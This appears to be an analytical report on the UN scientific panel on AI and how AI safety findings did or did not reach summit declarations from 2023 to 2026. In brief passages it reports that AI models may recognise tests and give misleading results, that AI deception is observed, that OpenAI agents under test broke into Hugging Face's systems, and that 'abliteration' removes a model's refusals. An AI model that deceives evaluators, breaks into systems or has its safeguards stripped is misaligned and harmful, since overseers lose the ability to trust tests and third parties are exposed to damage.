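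Relying on company evidence is less of a weakness here than in most places. Other programmers can confirm that a disclosed flaw in public software exists, and Mozilla had to fix the ones in Firefox, though outsiders cannot verify how many false alarms the model raised or how much help it had. UK AISI had also independently tested Mythos Preview in April on a simulated company network.

The box also contains an arithmetic error. The panel describes a "1,000% surge" in Firefox security fixes, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but those figures amount to a rise of between 1,310% and 2,015%. The error makes the model look less impressive, so it was presumably accidental.

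Company documents are the right source for claims about the companies' safety policies. When the panel writes that developers set their own thresholds for withholding a model, it cites the policies in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set them.

### Broad consensus

In the disclaimer at the front of the report, the panel states that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous".

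Ressa described the process differently at the launch. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which everyone agreed. But if no member has to endorse every point, the report can't be a minimum that all 40 accept. It is more like the centre of the group's opinion. A negotiator who treats it as a minimum might argue that even the most sceptical member accepts a particular sentence, when that member may have opposed it.

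The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement, and it does so on economics. It cites both American evidence that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground and Danish data showing almost no effect, and it gives forecasts of AI's contribution to growth that differ tenfold. It is much less open about disagreement over the technology's future. The science chapter's main takeaway is that the field is advancing towards agents that work together "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". Bengio was more careful with journalists and acknowledged more of the disagreement. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, a view for which he saw no evidence, and that self-improvement was "just one plausible scenario".

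The panel also states some findings more firmly in the summary than in the chapters. It writes in the section on testing that models "may understand" when someone is testing them, but in the summary that the ability of leading models to recognise tests and produce misleading results "grows". The panel cites a single survey from 2024 for its statement that deception by AI is "increasingly observed in practice", and that survey can't show any increase since then.

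Agreement also shaped the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. Salvaggio concedes that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. The panel also writes that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable", so readers of the full text will see that people are responsible. But people drafting later documents are more likely to copy a definition than a bullet point on page 38.

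### Truth and preferences

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked why the panel made no recommendations. One from Al Jazeera asked why it had not called for an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and would "pollute" its ability to supply evidence. He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences. People who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep the two apart. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

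The panel had good reason to avoid recommendations. The United States had voted against the panel, and a recommendation would have given opponents an easy target. Its 40 members may also agree on the evidence but not on what to do about it. An AFP journalist said the IPCC had spent decades explaining climate science without much success, and asked whether the panel could at least spell out what each course of action would lead to. Neither co-chair took up that suggestion, though an "if, then" statement, like the IPCC's three carbon budgets of 2013, is compatible with the panel's mandate.

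In practice the panel did not always separate facts from preferences. It wrote that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". It also suggested that Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" poorer countries. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* then criticised the fund as the panel's proposed response. The panel had mentioned the fund in only half a sentence, but a body that avoids recommendations might have done better not to mention its patron's project.

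Ressa went further in the press release announcing the findings, calling the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" too high (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). How high a risk is can be a scientific question, but whether it is too high depends on what people want, so by Bengio's distinction her statement expresses a preference. At one point in the press conference she said she was speaking "not as a panel chair", but few viewers will keep track of which remarks she made in which role.

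Guterres spoke before either co-chair. United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that he told governments "Do not wait" and added that nobody could now claim not to have known. He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. The panel had described a dilemma in which governments may act too late if they wait for evidence and wrongly if they don't. Guterres, who is entitled as Secretary-General to urge governments to act, mentioned only the risk of waiting. Because he opened the event and was also quoted in the press release, his conclusion reached the public together with the findings, and a government that disliked it could blame the panel.

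Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, claimed in the same press release that the realities in the report were "independently verified". The panel reviews existing research but does not verify it.

### The critics from Umeå

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel expected readers to take its independence on trust. The five researchers, who work at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden, did not accuse the panel of being captured. Dignum had herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

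In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, but does not state how much each gave, on what conditions, or whether in cash or in kind. Members must disclose their interests, but the report contains no declarations. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, lets the public search its experts' declarations.

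They also objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreement, and that it relied on evidence from developers after warning about the practice. The second objection is partly unfair. One of their examples, the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling, comes from METR, which is a research nonprofit, not a developer.

Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They wrote that it was unclear whether governments filter the panel's output, but the panel's FAQ had already stated that its findings need no UN review or approval, and the report states that the members had full discretion over the content. They thought the report put catastrophic risk first and treated existing harms thinly. This criticism fits the co-chairs' remarks better than the report, where five of the eight main findings concern unequal access, local conditions, disinformation and human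 rights. They also accused the panel of neglecting laws already in force, although the panel wrote that most of the necessary instruments exist. And they quoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", when the panel had written only that it didn't expect any member to endorse every point.

Tucker and colleagues proposed five remedies, of which the panel could adopt the first three by itself:

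- Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree.
- Publish meeting summaries, submissions and replies to outside experts.
- Present competing views, with a stated level of confidence in each.
- Publish every member's interests and every donor's terms, and set up a committee that can exclude members with a conflict.
- Pool the donations, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

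Publishing the donors' terms would carry little risk. Publishing records of the discussions would be riskier, because a member from a country with an authoritarian government might speak less freely if that government could read them later. The panel could avoid this by recording minority views without names. The ozone treaty's technology experts already record minority views.

Governments had foreseen the problem that the last remedy addresses. Oweke writes that they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for money and for mandates on AI, and that they preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies. Gill, who heads that office, coordinates the secretariat anyway, with help from other agencies. The panel has some protection, because the three people who helped to edit and draft the report answer to the panel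 on its content and wording, and to the UN University only on administrative matters. The report lists nine more UN staff as rapporteurs but does not explain what they did.

The panel does not appear to have publicly answered the Umeå researchers or published rules of procedure since. Conflicts of interest came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A searchable register of interests would have let anyone judge such a claim.

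### What delegations wanted to know

Bengio and Ressa had met the General Assembly on 19 June, and Bengio later said that delegates asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and sovereignty. Governments did not yet have the report, so these questions are better evidence of what they hoped to learn than of what they thought of the findings. The questions were consistent with what some governments had said in February, when China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and Iran insisted that it listen to developing countries. The British and EU delegates had talked instead about independence and scientific rigour.

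More than 30 of the panel's 40 members planned to attend the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a forum for sharing practices and finding common ground, with no power to regulate, so governments did not have to accept or reject any finding there. The panel therefore avoided a fight like the one at Katowice over whether to "welcome" the IPCC's report, but no government has committed itself to the panel's conclusions, and the United States could ignore them without diplomatic consequences.

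In its report, the panel offered to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and to accept "new tasks as set by Member States". Governments may therefore be able to choose what the panel studies, even though they cannot edit its findings. Developing countries had asked for a modest channel of this kind during the negotiations, and the panel has now opened one voluntarily. But without published rules, it is hard to know how members would handle a request they thought was political.

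### Briefs and the 2027 report

In July the panel listed possible subjects for shorter thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether existing AI rules work, but its first two briefs covered none of these.

The panel released the first brief on 21 September 2026, in an "advance unedited version", as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief examines how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to Oweke. The break-in was still recent, and waiting for the editors would have meant missing the leaders. But the panel was publishing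 an unedited text in the UN's most political week, on the subject for which its co-chair is best known.

The second brief, in November, dealt with capacity-building, which China had pressed in February and delegates had raised in June. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in the UN Innovation Network's library, summarises it. Countries don't have to build frontier models to benefit from AI, and tools for specific tasks have already helped in health and farming. Users can get around a model's safeguards more easily in some less common languages, so the panel points to tests developed with native speakers. The Network of AI institutes had reached a similar conclusion in its joint exercises.

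The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York that May. This gives it about ten months after the preliminary report, which came out four months after the panel first met. The members' terms run until early 2029, so the same 40 people should also write the 2028 report.

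## What summit declarations took from the safety findings

The most direct test of influence is to compare the findings governments had before a summit with the text they agreed there. Reports or test results came out shortly before all four AI summits. Governments warned of "catastrophic" harm in the first declaration. The evidence had grown by the fourth summit, but the word "risk" does not appear in its declaration. Warnings returned in November 2026, in a declaration with far fewer signatories.

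| Text | Findings available beforehand | Frontier risks named | Main commitments | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK risk paper | Hacking, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | Shared research, safety testing | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report, UK AISI's first test results | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Links between institutes, work on risk thresholds | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU |
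| Paris, February 2025 | First full edition of the report | None (only risks to the integrity of information) | Observatory on AI's energy use | 58 (press count) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second edition of the report | None | Voluntary platforms and principles | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | UN panel's first report and brief, institutes' tests of new models | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment, loss of control | Standard format for test results, incident alerts | 9 governments and 9 companies |

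### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the word "risk" 18 times. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The British government's discussion paper, published the week before, covered the same dangers, but the declaration does not cite it. Because the British government also hosted the talks on the declaration, the overlap does not show that the paper persuaded anyone.

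China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks of frontier AI, so they were mostly requesting findings. The declaration also covered bias, privacy and help for developing countries.

Six months later, delegates in Seoul had the interim report and UK AISI's test results. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a longer statement. In it, they named two severe risks that the interim report had discussed: that AI could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and that it could evade human oversight. UK AISI published its results the day before the summit, almost certainly too late to change a text that so many governments had to approve.

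### Paris: the missing report and the two refusals

France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave investment a prominent place, with President Macron announcing €109 billion of private investment in France. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Some participating organisations hastily arranged their own presentations on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussion of the new edition of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

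*Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott's slides for a university seminar in New Zealand, points out that the summit's statement does not mention the report, which had come out twelve days before the summit opened. In a line quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues sources on AI, the signatories commended the role of the Bletchley summit, which had commissioned the report. The passages quoted in Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* mention only one risk, to "the integrity of information".

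The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China, India and the EU among the signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign for different reasons, but neither disputed any scientific finding. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government thought the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

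The British reason sounds like a complaint that the text had ignored the evidence on security, and it fits the new name the UK gave its institute three days after the summit. But a year later the UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security and is no clearer about global governance. This time the United States had endorsed the text too. British ministers may have lowered their standards, or in Paris they may have cared more about staying close to Washington than they said.

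### New Delhi: ninety countries and no risks

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, on "emerging risks", came out on 3 February 2026. Sixteen days later, governments met to conclude a declaration that never uses the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". The closest passage in the official text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is about security. Governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

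The signatories had heard about the risks. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Bengio also presented his report in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

Timing explains a little of why the declaration doesn't refer to the report. The EU gave notice in mid-January that it meant to begin talks on the text, according to the title of the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from 10 February, differs from the final version only in spelling, grammar and punctuation. Two days later, EU officials were arranging to approve it in writing, under the heading *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The text was therefore practically finished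 a week after the report came out. That might excuse the lack of a reference to the new edition, but the previous edition had been available for a year and the two updates for months.

India had chosen a different subject for its summit. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the host aimed to move the conversation towards "demonstrable impact", with panels on using AI in finance, health care and farming. The industry's forecasts did not change the declaration's text either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested at the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away".

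The wording also made the text easy to sign. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and governments "take note" of seven of the summit's own products, including a playbook on training workers, rather than "welcome" them. Brookings says the voluntary and non-binding language may be one reason the United States endorsed this declaration after refusing the one in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, still told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI.

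Press reports give different numbers of endorsers because countries kept joining. India's technology minister first announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* then reported a total of 91, and the ministry's list has 92. Construction World also described the declaration as a framework for assessing and addressing the effects of advanced AI, but nothing in the declaration's text fits that description.

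### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted another meeting, and this time frontier risks were the main subject. In the Paris Call, the participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

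The list of signatories changed within a day. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four other organisations, including Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, omits the company Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to the urgent priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

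The text cites no scientific report. The participants based their priorities on "today's discussions" and on earlier political initiatives, such as the Seoul company commitments and a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway to control frontier models. Some of the vocabulary comes from technical research. The developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. Somebody who knew the research must have helped draft the passage, but a reader can't trace it to any particular finding.

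For anyone who follows test results, the most useful promise is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would make it easier to compare governments' results. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive", and UK AISI used a similar exception in 2024 when it said it would publish only a selection of its results. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits.

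### The appeal from Barbados

Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He spoke in Bridgetown at a special AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked for a shared understanding of emerging risks and credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. The summit's call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

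The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the UN's scientific panel gives every country the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither account reports him citing a particular finding. He used the panel's existence to argue that a common framework was possible, which doesn't depend on what the panel found. He has little time left to pursue that framework, since he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

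At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Leaders would probably have talked about AI even without scientific reports, though, because more than a billion people now use it.

### Influence outside the declarations

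The declarations may show only part of a report's influence, because officials can learn from a report without citing it. The best evidence of this comes from a closed discussion in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarised. Participants thought that international forums had come to describe AI risk more similarly, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. Both reports covered job losses, biological risks, cyberattacks and deepfake harassment.

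That impression comes from an unstated number of anonymous experts who follow these reports professionally. Bengio also chairs or co-chairs both projects, so some of the agreement between them is expected. Two details in the summary are more persuasive because anyone can check them against published laws. Participants noted that the reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. The incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. Lawmakers in China and the United States have therefore used the same body of work that summit negotiators were leaving out of their declarations.

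The summits clearly affected institutions, but mostly through political decisions that led to safety findings, rather than findings that shaped the decisions. After Bletchley, a minister told the UK Parliament that the results included Bengio's report and the new AI Safety Institute. At Seoul, leaders announced that they intended to link such institutes, and nine of the Network's ten founding members had signed the Seoul declaration. These bodies kept working when later declarations omitted their subject. In the Paris Call, governments turned to the Network to make test results easier to compare.

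Company commitments closely followed the summits' themes. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. IAPS judges that the practical effect is limited, because several signatories have not published the safety frameworks they promised and compliance on transparency and outside testing has been uneven. Zhipu (now Z.ai), one of the 16, later released GLM-5.2 without any results on its safeguards.

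In New Delhi, developers promised only to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The second promise resembles a finding from the Network's joint exercises that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. But its stated aim, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, was "effectiveness of AI systems across languages", which can improve without making the systems safer.

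The Paris Call restored some of what had been agreed in Seoul. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They did not promise to hold back a model whose risks were too high. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments but did not sign this weaker set.

### Why did so little reach the texts?

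Bengio's report and the UN panel's report make no policy recommendations, so negotiators had no proposal to copy. That may explain why the commitments are vague, but it can't explain why the New Delhi declaration doesn't name the risks. The British discussion paper of 2023 did not state government policy, yet governments at Bletchley named the risks it described. IPCC reports don't prescribe policy either, and governments still put the 45% emissions cut into the Glasgow pact. The AI reports had no comparable number linking an agreed goal to the action it would require.

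A change of government partly explains the American reversal. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused to sign in Paris three weeks after President Trump took office. But Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi were already in power when their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, and they later hosted the two summits that dropped its warnings.

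Developing countries' priorities also had some effect. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This explanation fits New Delhi, the first of the summits in the Global South, better than Paris, which a rich country hosted. The two priorities are also compatible. Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia signed at Bletchley, Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call, and the participants in Barbados asked for both computing power and control of frontier models at the same meeting.

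Economic competition is the strongest of these explanations. France and India both used their summits to attract investment, and India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. A host courting AI investors has little reason to fill the declaration with warnings about AI. The American delegation came to New Delhi to promote exports of American chips and models. Competition could also explain why the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are absent from the Paris Call.

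The race for investment does not explain why Macron hosted a summit that sidelined frontier risks in February 2025 and a meeting devoted to them 21 months later, because the race had not eased. Events may have mattered more. In 2026 Mythos Preview found old flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Both companies signed the Paris Call, in which the participants asked for faster warnings about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". No public record shows that the break-in prompted that passage, but a real incident involving two signatories is harder to leave out than a report.
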